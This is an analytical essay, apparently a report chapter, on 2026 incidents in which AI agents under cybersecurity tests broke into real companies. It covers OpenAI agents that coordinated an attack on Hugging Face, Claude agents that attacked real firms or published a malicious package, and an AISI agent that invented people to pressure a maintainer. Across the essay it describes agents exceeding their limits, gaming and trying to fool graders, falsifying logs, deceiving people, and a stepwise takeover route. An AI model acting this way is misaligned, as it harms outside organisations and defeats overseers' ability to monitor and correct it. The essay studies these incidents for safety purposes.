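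Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them the right answer to every task. They could have passed by submitting these flags. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also read their transcripts to check that they had obtained the flag through the intended flaw. They spent days trying to fool this scorer, although OpenAI had not set up any such check.

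Some agents tried to replace the software they were supposed to attack with an easier version, others tried to interfere with the grading, and others tried to alter the records of what they had done. Agents that had already seen their flags by cheating described themselves as "poisoned", because they expected the grader to find the evidence and fail them. One of these agents became the main organiser and gave out hundreds of assignments.

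This work led to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents hoped its servers held records of other ExploitGym runs that would give them some clue to how the grader worked. METR had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the researchers didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
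|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| To carry out another agent's assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| To reset the software under attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. METR emphasizes the scorer, which seems more convincing because many of the agents were already sure that their tasks had no solution. On either account, the goal was narrow, and neither OpenAI nor METR describes an agent with ambitions beyond the tests.

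An agent doesn't need an ambitious goal to carry out a large attack. These agents were only trying to pass a test, which is closer to the first section's example of giving advice on one share trade than to its example of making as much money as possible. An agent with a narrow goal stops once it achieves that goal, but if the task is impossible, it never reaches that point. The agents could always try one more thing, and OpenAI had given some of them enough computing time to continue for days. OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents reason, the more likely they were to end up on the message board.

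### Taking risks for the group

Some agents hurt their own chances in order to help other agents. An agent could test whether an easier version of the software would load only by disabling its original target, which it could not restore if the test failed. Others left behind programs that would report on the scorer after the agents had submitted their answers, when the information could no longer help them.

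The organisers sent recruiters to find volunteers, mostly among agents that had nearly used up their budgets. One agent agreed to an experiment and then tried to delay it. Another pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the volunteer was already poisoned and that the result could save hundreds of others. The volunteer weighed its remaining budget against fairness and the benefit to the group, and apparently decided to go ahead. In a separate experiment, an agent tried a method that might crash it and never returned, and the others posted warnings against repeating the method.

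Many of the volunteers had little to lose because they believed they had already failed. The agent that had invented the reporting programs still expected to pass, however, and it deleted its own program shortly before submitting because it judged the risk to its score too high.

These agents ended their own runs because they expected others to continue the work, which complicates the usual argument that a system will avoid being switched off. An agent whose goal includes the success of many similar agents may have little reason to preserve itself. Its willingness to stop would then be poor evidence that the group as a whole would let people shut it down.

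OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only a small minority found the board. But more than 90% of 533 agents active there before or during the attack quickly joined in. This is some evidence for Hubinger's view that copies of a model could act together, though the agents were far from perfectly organised. They overwrote each other's work and ignored each other's requests to stop, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan.

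### They knew it was out of bounds

The agents' instructions and reasoning count against the claim, made by some security experts after the break-in, that the model had simply done what OpenAI asked it to do. ExploitGym's instructions were to use one specific flaw. METR found many statements by agents that the attack was outside the task, and no agent that thought the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

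A few agents refused some or all of the activity. One called it malicious and decided to avoid it. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's servers. A third considered sending a researcher a misleading email from a hijacked account to ask for access to private data. It first asked the board, where another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security. The agent that objected had itself found the Hugging Face credentials and was apparently willing to break into a company.

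The agents' ethical reservations usually gave way. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

No agent told a human what was happening. METR's search found at most six that considered it. Some thought reporting the problem was not their job, and others saw no easy way to reach anybody.

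### What training may have reinforced

About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed the model's training and found cases in which it had rewarded the kind of behaviour that later caused trouble.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, although the site gave it no way to set one. It took control of its machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. Each reward made similar shortcuts more likely.

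OpenAI found that the model probed its surroundings in forbidden ways increasingly often over part of one training run. Forbidden communication between agents remained about as common, but serious forms of it, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this began with legitimate training in teamwork. It had taught models to work together through an official tool, and some began to do so without it.

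This account is plausible, but OpenAI worked it out afterwards, and METR's inquiry did not cover training. A rising rate of forbidden probing doesn't by itself show that the model was becoming more inclined to break rules, because it might also have been getting better at finding openings or being given more tasks it couldn't solve in the intended way.

Højmark and colleagues tested inclination more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They took versions of an older OpenAI model, o3, from different stages of one training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader favoured one behaviour and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. Versions from later in the run more often chose the behaviour the grader favoured. This suggests that reinforcement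 learning can shift a model's priorities towards satisfying whatever scores it, as well as teach it particular tricks.

The ExploitGym agents behaved much as one would expect from this result. They held the flag back for days because they thought the grader would object, whereas a model with only a habit of grabbing flags would have submitted it immediately. Many of them turned from their tasks to the system that would judge them. In this they resemble Bostrom's AI that wants to please its sponsor and eventually finds a more direct way to do so than good work.

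Reward-seeking explains the agents' sacrifices less well, because an agent gains no score from helping others after its own run has ended. Training in teamwork may have given the model a separate tendency to help other agents. A result about o3 also may not fully apply to a newer model with different training.

### Resources, control and deception

There is strong evidence that the agents acquired resources, and this is the clearest real case so far of instrumental convergence. They gained internet access, other people's credentials, a rented computing environment and administrator rights at two companies. Of the 100 agents in METR's sample, 66 aimed to get broadly useful infrastructure or credentials. Most of this was obviously connected to the agents' goals, unlike ROME's coin mining.

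The evidence that the agents resisted control is more mixed. They got round the limits on their sandboxes and found a new way out after OpenAI closed the old one. On the wiki, agents tried to preserve their pages as a moderator deleted them. But METR does not report any agent resisting an attempt to shut it down. When Hugging Face revoked its credentials, one agent assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait, and another told the board that the credential no longer worked.

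The agents were harder to stop as a group than individually. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left in the package store. Nobody has shown that the earlier agents left it there for this purpose. Even so, ending the original agents' runs would not have removed the access they had gained. OpenAI later had to delete 22 administrator accounts and shut down hundreds of places in the store that agents had used for messages.

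Deception was common, but most of it was aimed at software. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's transcripts showed interest in falsifying their records. In 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, METR found that agents had falsified parts of the record, so that it showed a different action or result from the real one. The cases METR found were all small, obvious tests. More skilful falsification would be harder to detect, but if agents had done this, METR would have expected to find some cases between the obvious and the skilful.

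OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. That is hard to reconcile with METR's 7% figure, because METR got its transcripts from OpenAI. The monitors may use a separate record, but neither report explains the discrepancy. The discrepancy matters because people outside the company can learn about agents' behaviour only from records like these.

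METR found only rare and weak signs that agents tried to deceive people, such as the bland label on the malicious code that an agent submitted to Hugging Face. This finding is less certain than it looks because METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search for such cases, and its inquiry did not cover the advice on the wiki about hiding from human monitors.

The agents also made little effort to hide their reasoning. They wrote openly about cheating, even when they believed a grader would read their transcripts. This is quite unlike a treacherous turn, and OpenAI could have caught them by reading what they wrote. Catching agents this way may become harder, since OpenAI has found that the reasoning of its newer model Astra reveals considerably less about possible misbehaviour.

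### How much the test explains

Several facts make the break-in weaker evidence about AI in general. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* points out that a cybersecurity test naturally suggests hacking and that OpenAI had turned off some of the model's usual guardrails. OpenAI did this to measure what its models could do without them. In preliminary experiments after the break-in, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

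A reduction that large suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting, but it might not be enough when agents run a very large number of tasks. If agents attacked outside systems in 2% of hard tasks in the test setting, and the usual protections reduced this to 0.02%, a company that ran a million such tasks would still see about 200 attacks.

The hacking test also can't explain everything, because the earliest notes came from agents working on a spreadsheet and a protein file, and the wiki agents were searching the web. Their behaviour was milder, but they had already begun to look for forbidden routes and collaborate without permission. ExploitGym seems to have turned this tendency into an attack by giving impossible tasks to agents that were good at hacking.

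OpenAI never intended to release the research model, and only a small number of its staff used it. Carlsmith's premises concern systems that people put to use, and developers might have corrected this one before release. This somewhat weakens the incident as evidence for the premise about the difficulty of alignment. It is less reassuring about harm, since the model broke into another company without being released.

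Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, has cautioned that the model may have had no alignment training. If so, the break-in shows what a capable model does without that training, but provides much less evidence about whether the training works. It would then be weak evidence for Carlsmith's premise about the difficulty of alignment, because the developer would not have tried to align the model.

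The published evidence doesn't settle whether Shlegeris is right. METR understood that OpenAI hadn't trained the model simply to comply with every request or built it to demonstrate dangerous behaviour, but OpenAI removed some details of the model's training from METR's report. OpenAI now plans to apply alignment training across more of its reinforcement learning, which suggests that this training didn't cover all of it before.

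The best evidence that a lack of alignment training does not explain the break-in is that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had released to the public, took part. Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents involved, and some of its agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers and copied private data. But Sol was also running without its usual safeguards, and its agents had joined a message board that the research model dominated, so they may have copied behavior they would not have started themselves.

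A fair test would give the same impossible tasks to two versions of one model, with and without alignment training, and without involving other models. Outsiders can't run this test on the research model because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it. The company told METR that OpenAI's own researchers can't use the model either.

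## Test agents that broke into real companies and tried to deceive a real person

After OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes six runs in which Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had turned off the filters that normally block hacking, but the models had their usual safety training, so the doubt about missing alignment training doesn't apply to these break-ins.

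Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a Claude agent in one of its tests had invented people to persuade a programmer to accept malicious code. The two sets of tests differed in what the agents knew about their surroundings. Anthropic had wrongly told its agents that they had no internet access, whereas AISI gave its agents access on purpose.

### Real targets in a simulated exercise

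In tests that an outside company, Irregular, built for Anthropic, an agent had to retrieve a flag from a machine in a fictional network. The prompt described the network as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. The prompt set no limits on where the agent could look for the flag.

Four of the six runs used Claude Opus 4.7. When it couldn't get the flag from its intended target, it found a real company with almost the same name and attacked that instead. It took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data, and in one run it apparently deleted a user's account. The model recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

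A newer model, Claude Mythos 5, decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public collection most Python programmers install software from. Early in the run it reasoned that on the real internet this would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the systems were staged, mistaking genuine security certificates for fakes and treating the systems' date, 2026, as proof.

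The model took more than 1,300 further actions to get the package published, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 systems had installed it by then. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security companies that check new packages. One company's system leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into that company's live database.

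In the last of the six runs, the target given to an unreleased research model shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model tested at length whether the internet it had found was real, concluded that it was a replica, and broke into a neighbouring company's system. It later recognised that the company was real and stopped.

Anthropic's search had missed some runs. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. The model tried to end the task, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run and meanwhile broke into somebody else's machine. Repeatedly trying to stop is nearly the opposite of resisting shutdown, and a working exit command might have prevented the break-in.

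By the end of July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. These incidents were discovered only because another company's scandal prompted a search, so similar ones elsewhere may still be unknown.

### Whether a false belief is an excuse

Anthropic's July post called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that their targets were part of the exercise. On this account, the models resemble the employee in Carlsmith's comparison who gives a bad presentation. Someone who robs a bank believing it is a film set hasn't shown a willingness to rob banks, but we would judge the robber differently if there were no cameras, the cashier was crying and the robber had briefly wondered about both.

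On 9 September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and withdrew the claim. It said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

The best evidence of bias is that Mythos 5 was able to recognise real systems but mostly failed to while it had a task to finish. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the outputs it had received during the run, one at a time and without context. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only 1% of its actions.

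The researchers also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real people. Up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might soon after it settled on its plan, but almost none did by the time it published the package. The model admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers described the answer as a private note that operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise.

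None of this shows directly what the models would have done if they had believed their targets were real. To estimate that, Anthropic edited the transcripts at important moments and let the models continue from there.

| Model | What the researchers added | How often it went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | about 45% |
| | Hints that the internet was real | about 45% |
| | A flat statement that the connection led to the public internet | 0% |
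| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| | A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| | A notice on the site forbidding access | 23%, mostly just reading |
| | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Research model | Nothing | 94.5% |
| | A thought that the target was real | 0% |
| | A thought that the target was simulated | 100% |

With the hints, Mythos 5 noted that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it carried on about as often as before. The flat statement stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, although in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real, and its behavior depended on whether it had permission. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which the research model had stopped, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.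 This weakens one of the more reassuring details in the July post, that Anthropic's newest model had stopped by itself.

Instructions also became less effective within a few turns. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since reading it. The original run lasted nearly 1,900 actions.

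It is tempting to conclude that these models are safe as long as they know what is real, since a clear enough statement stopped all three. But how often a model attacks a real target depends on what it concludes as well as on what it does afterwards:

chance of attack = P(judges it fake) × P(attacks if it judges it fake) + P(judges it real) × P(attacks if it judges it real)

When Anthropic replayed the research model's deliberations, the model wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated 75% of the time. If such a model attacked 80% of the targets it judged to be fake and none that it judged to be real, it would attack 60% of real targets. If it made the mistake only 5% of the time, it would attack 4%. Good behaviour when the model correctly believes a target is real is therefore reassuring only if its beliefs are based on the evidence, and in this case they seem to have depended on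 the task instead.

This matters for the takeover argument because Carlsmith's premise about alignment difficulty concerns what systems do on the inputs they actually receive, so harm counts even if a model does it only when it has persuaded itself that the harm isn't real. However, Mythos 5's behaviour is also weak evidence against hidden goals, because a system planning a treacherous turn would behave well in a test, and Mythos 5 used the idea that it was in a test to justify going further. The evidence is only weak because a successful break-in looks like good behaviour in a hacking test.

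### How Mythos 5 came to be worse than other models

Anthropic could not find a single cause for the biased reasoning. Many training tasks take place in simulations, so a model may tend to conclude that it is in one whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model correctly judged that the setting was simulated and used that to excuse reckless or dishonest behaviour.

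Anthropic probably made things worse by removing a set of tasks from training. The tasks were impossible for a legitimate reason, and Anthropic rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early examples of these tasks and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls removing the tasks a mistake.

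Anthropic faced a mild version of the choice in Carlsmith's premise about alignment difficulty. It picked the model that was more attractive to use, partly because its tests couldn't show how much it was giving up. The episode doesn't show that an aligned version would have been much harder to build, since Anthropic had already built a more aligned model.

Later models also improved. Anthropic built a simulated version of the incidents and had an automated tester push each model towards misbehaviour. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into another party's system, in 82% of its runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33%, and Opus 5 in 31%. Some older models scored lower than both, so the rates don't steadily rise or fall with capability. In another simulation, based on the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight production models attacked the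 imitation site, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. This fits the view that rewarding shortcuts contributed to OpenAI's incident.

Anthropic did nearly all of this analysis itself and relied heavily on AI models to classify the results. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents for at least eight weeks. Anthropic has promised METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. METR should therefore be less restricted than it was at OpenAI.

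### An agent that invented people

AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks to compare the networks, for a total of 122 runs. It allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure what the models could do. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

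In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, but a maintainer refused it. The agent had researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press that maintainer to approve the code. SC Media names the project as myNetwork and reports that 24-year-old Sinan Can Demir warned the maintainer that the code contained malware. The agent then used a second account to try to discredit Demir. It also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

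Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI tools. One agent left public messages inviting others on the same challenge to work with it, and later agents found and reused its accounts. OpenAI's agents had found each other in much the same way.

AISI did not monitor the tests as they ran. It found out on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its machines, and it ended every run within an hour. It found that no one had been harmed as a result, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on somebody being alert.

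The test conditions gave the agents some encouragement to misbehave. The task was hard, and in a number of runs AISI had misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly believed it could succeed only by going beyond the task's scope. This situation resembles that of OpenAI's models on the ExploitGym tasks they had never solved. But some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't thought models with alignment training would need that instruction.

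Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. If he is right, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. But the set-up can't be the whole explanation, because the five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs. They may have been better behaved, or not capable enough to try.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior". The name suits an agent that does exactly what it was asked to do, but by means the person asking would have forbidden. AISI similarly says that the agent did all this to complete the task.

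A false belief is a weaker excuse here than in Anthropic's tests, because AISI never told the agents that they were offline. But the network they had to attack was simulated, so an agent might have thought the maintainer was part of the exercise too. AISI describes its evidence on this as mixed. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors in about a quarter of the runs where it did severe harm.

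### A false tip and a forbidden form

The cases Anthropic disclosed on 9 October are milder, but some arose outside hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction to reach paid data, and avoiding limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic rated the cases significantly less severe than the break-ins and said they had minimal effect.

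Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip to Philadelphia police while doing its assigned job of making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and buying things, but not submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. The police system flagged the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it. Police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

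*AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports another case, in which Claude submitted a federal government form despite explicit instructions not to. This is a clearer failure than Haiku 4.5's, because Haiku 4.5's instructions had not ruled out what it did.

The tip was probably less sinister than it sounds. The lie gained the model nothing except a completed form, and the model had no reason to want the police to believe the lie. A model that fills any empty box with plausible text would do the same. For the takeover argument, the case is better evidence that the model was careless about the truth than that it was acting strategically.

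### What the rates allow

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate is less informative than it looks because it depends on which runs Anthropic counted. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, a great many of them unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, though the behaviour is almost the same. The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which an agent was stuck and could reach the internet, but Anthropic has not published it.

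AISI's figures are much higher. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. That is nearly 5,000 times the rate of one in 23,500. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs. If the runs were independent, the result for Mythos 5 would be compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 35%. But some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs weren't independent and the uncertainty is larger.

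A gap of that size between two sets of hacking tests should discourage anyone from applying either rate to ordinary use. A rough formula shows what is missing:

rate in ordinary use = share of tasks that create similar conditions × rate under those conditions × chance that safeguards miss it

The two estimates here use 20% for the middle term, which is close to AISI's figure for Mythos 5. If one task in 100,000 creates similar conditions and safeguards miss one attempt in 100, an incident happens once in 50 million tasks. If one task in 1,000 creates them and safeguards miss one attempt in ten, an incident happens once in 50,000 tasks. Both sets of guesses seem defensible, and the results differ by a factor of 1,000. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often such conditions arise in ordinary use.

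There are good reasons to expect a low rate, since few customers ask for an attack and Anthropic found that the filters on its released models would have blocked the three main incidents. But ordinary agents often have internet access, and people unintentionally give them impossible tasks. Some models also try to get around restrictions when the task doesn't involve hacking. In simulated coding and data tasks that an agent could finish only by crossing the boundary of its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

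### Deception that nobody asked for

AISI emphasises that nobody instructed its agent to deceive. The agent tried to deceive a person as a means of getting past them to reach its goal. Instrumental convergence would lead us to expect this behaviour, which also matches an item in the Forecasting Research Institute's power-seeking question. Until this summer, most evidence of such behaviour came from experiments with fictional people.

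Still, AISI did ask for an attack, and human attackers routinely trick people as well as machines. The agent could have learned deception as one of a hacker's methods, without having a general tendency to lie when it is useful. Elsewhere, METR found elements of both overreach and deception in 25 of the 44 incidents it catalogued, but it had collected cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, so that proportion doesn't show how common deception is.

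This deception also differed from the kind in the takeover argument, which is about systems that deceive their operators. AISI's agent lied to outsiders who stood between it and its goal. The agent used an anonymity network to get past GitHub's restrictions, and that alerted AISI to what it was doing. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide what it had done in the break-ins the company investigated.

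The agents might have deceived their operators too if the operators had got in their way. Nobody at AISI or Anthropic objected while the agents were working. Demir was the only person who publicly challenged AISI's agent, and it responded by disguising its record and attacking his credibility. A test in which an operator questions the agent halfway through an impossible task would be much better evidence of how it treats the people in charge of it.

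A model can also mislead its overseers without intending to. Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors over the record of Mythos 5's attack. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it judged the activity to be allowed based on Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. However, hiding the reasoning from monitors would not be a general solution. The same monitor caught the research model's break-in only because that model had written down the harm it was doing.

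## How far the 2026 incidents were from a takeover

The break-ins of 2026 did not reduce humanity's control over its future. Researchers and commentators disagree about how far the agents were from a takeover, and some draw opposite conclusions from the same facts.

The most alarming estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's report on the attack on Hugging Face. She compared the attack with a typical reward hack of six months earlier, in which a single agent edited the tests it had to pass or opened a file of answers. With that hack as the starting point, she wrote, the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes the line and her reasons.

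Cotra was judging how the agents were inclined to behave. Far more agents took part than in earlier cases, and they cooperated, worked towards their aim for days, and were more deceptive. She thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to try very hard to keep a hidden presence inside an AI company.

Her 50% describes how far the incidents went toward a takeover, not how likely a takeover is. It has no unit, because a number of agents can't be added to a degree of deceptiveness, and the second half could be much harder than the first. The July agents succeeded on computers that OpenAI was barely watching, whereas a takeover would have to succeed against people trying to stop it. The estimate is easier to assess one step at a time.

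### Cotra's route to a takeover

In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra describes the route to a takeover in detail. It starts with a rogue deployment, in which AI agents run on a company's computers without its knowledge or control. Agents that had gained an employee's level of access could launch new agents, instruct them and leave them unmonitored. Cotra imagines 100 to 10,000 of these agents using too little of the company's computing power for anyone to notice.

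AI companies finish new models every few weeks. The hidden agents could recruit each one, or tamper with its training data to make it loyal to them. Meanwhile, the company's staff would be handing more and more of their research to AI, including to models the agents had already compromised. Eventually the agents would control the company and the development of its future models. If governments and armed forces depended on those models by then, the agents could seize hard power, such as control of weapons.

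| Step | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents break into the AI company's own systems | Strong. Agents had full administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster by 19 July |
| They set up a rogue deployment | None. The agents METR studied apparently lacked permission to launch others, and no outsider has examined what happened after 13 July |
| They disable or mislead the company's monitoring | Partial. Agents falsified some records of their own actions, but an alert still exposed them on 19 July |
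| They bring newer models into the group | Slight. Agents running on another model used access that earlier agents had left behind, perhaps by accident |
| They control the company and the training of its models | None |
| Governments and armed forces depend on those models | None from the incidents, because this step is up to people |
| Agents seize hard power | None |

The incidents provide little or no support for five of the seven steps. If each of those five had an 80% chance, given the steps before it, all five would happen about 33% of the time. With a 50% chance for each, that would fall to about 3%. Cotra gives no such numbers and says only that the later steps seem plausible. The summer's evidence can't show which figure is closer, because nearly all of it is about the first steps.

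The missing second step matters most because every later step depends on agents that nobody knows about. OpenAI had launched every agent in the July attack with a specific task and a fixed budget, and the agents constantly reasoned about their budgets. Cotra believes that if one of them had found an easy way to launch more agents, it would have posted the method on the message board and others would have used it. That fits how readily they collected other resources, but it remains a guess because they never had the chance to launch more agents.

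The nearest thing to a lasting foothold was at Hugging Face. The company reported that the agents had built a self-restarting fleet of processes across 11 machines, so deleting the processes would not have been enough. Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild one of its main clusters. However, the models directing the fleet were still running at OpenAI, so the attack lost its coordinators when most of the agents stopped on 12 July.

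Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast, went further in an article that Platformer quotes. He argued that the public evidence is consistent with agents having set up a hidden deployment at OpenAI after 12 July, or having copied their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) elsewhere. He doubts that either happened, because "we'd see the fires from space by now". This is a poor reason for doubt, since a hidden group that still cared only about passing ExploitGym would have no reason to cause visible damage. It is more reassuring that the agents of 19 July were conspicuous as soon as they gained access, and that OpenAI shut them down quickly.

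### Why the agents were so easy to notice

Cotra considers the agents' indifference to people the most comforting part of the episode. The agents hardly thought about human oversight. When a person was directly in their way, they did something sensible to avoid suspicion, but they didn't plan even one or two steps ahead for how people would react.

Cotra doesn't expect this to last. The same models write poetry and give relationship advice, so they understand people fairly well. They took their ideas about the grader from a published paper that described an automated check. If the paper had described human reviewers, Cotra thinks the models would probably have started an equally ambitious project to fool those reviewers. She sees no reason to think that would have been harder than what they did.

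Nobody can test this on the main model, because OpenAI has closed off access to it. But the British test described in the previous section provides some support for it. When a programmer publicly challenged that agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. An agent can therefore start hiding its conduct from people once they become an obstacle.

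A company might also misread the signs of a hidden deployment. Cotra says that if hidden agents corrupted the AI models that an investigation like METR's relies on, the investigators might blame the errors on the usual sloppiness. For these reasons, she thinks what happened in July may be the clearest warning shot anyone ever gets.

### What could happen in six months

Some readers of Cotra's post thought she was predicting a takeover within six months and asked how that could happen. One listed the means usually suggested, including advanced nanotechnology, superhuman persuasion, an army of robots, an engineered pathogen and nuclear weapons, and pointed out that AI systems would not have most of them so soon.

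The objection is sound, but she didn't make the claim it disputes. Her six-month estimate applies only to the first stage, when she expects the most advanced agents to be able to set up a rogue deployment. The later stages would take longer, and in her account the agents would need no exotic weapon, because people would gradually put AI in charge of research, administration and armed forces.

If this answer is right, the route depends on how quickly people hand things over to AI. Cotra is very unsure when AI will outperform human experts in every field, and Patel thinks the rapid automation of AI research may not begin in earnest until the 2030s. A hidden deployment might therefore have to remain undetected for years. If the company had a 5% chance of discovering it each month, it would have a 54% chance of remaining undetected for one year but only a 5% chance of remaining undetected for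 five.

Cotra accepts that more time gives people more chances to notice, but replies that each new model could help the group hide better. If the monthly chance of discovery starts at 5% and halves every year, the deployment has a 31% chance of going undiscovered for five years. The disagreement over timing is therefore partly about whether hidden agents would improve at hiding faster than companies improve at searching.

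### Whether a mild first case is reassuring

The economist Tyler Cowen thought people were drawing only the frightening conclusions from the attack. In Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?*, he saw reason to worry more because the attack came sooner and was more dramatic than he had expected. But he also saw reason to worry less because an inferior Chinese system seemed to have done fine as a defence and, as far as anyone could tell, nobody was harmed. He called the net effect indeterminate.

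How large the first update should be depends on what a person expected beforehand. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) reports that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already led the research group Epoch AI to expect that leading models could carry out such an attack. Someone who had followed those results learned little about capability in July, but could still have learned something about whether agents would attack a company without being asked to.

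Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rejected both reassuring updates. According to his post *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Hugging Face first tried to use leading American models for help, but their safety filters misclassified the request as an attack and blocked it. The company then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model anyone can download, to analyze records of the intrusion. GLM-5.2 explained some technical details but didn't identify the culprit, and by Alexander's account the attack was already over.

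Alexander also overstated his case when he wrote that the attackers got everything they wanted and left. METR later found that most of the agents had stopped for an unknown reason and that Hugging Face had locked out the rest. But Hugging Face did this only after the agents' coordinators were no longer active, so the episode is much weaker evidence that defences work than it would have been if Hugging Face had removed the agents earlier.

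Alexander used three comparisons to answer the point that nobody was harmed. A patient with early cancer notices only a mild cough. The first bomb to fall on Pearl Harbor hits an empty part of a ship. The outermost cloud of a hurricane brings light rain. In each case, a mild first sign doesn't show that the danger is mild, because cancers and hurricanes get worse, and an air raid drops many bombs, any of which could kill.

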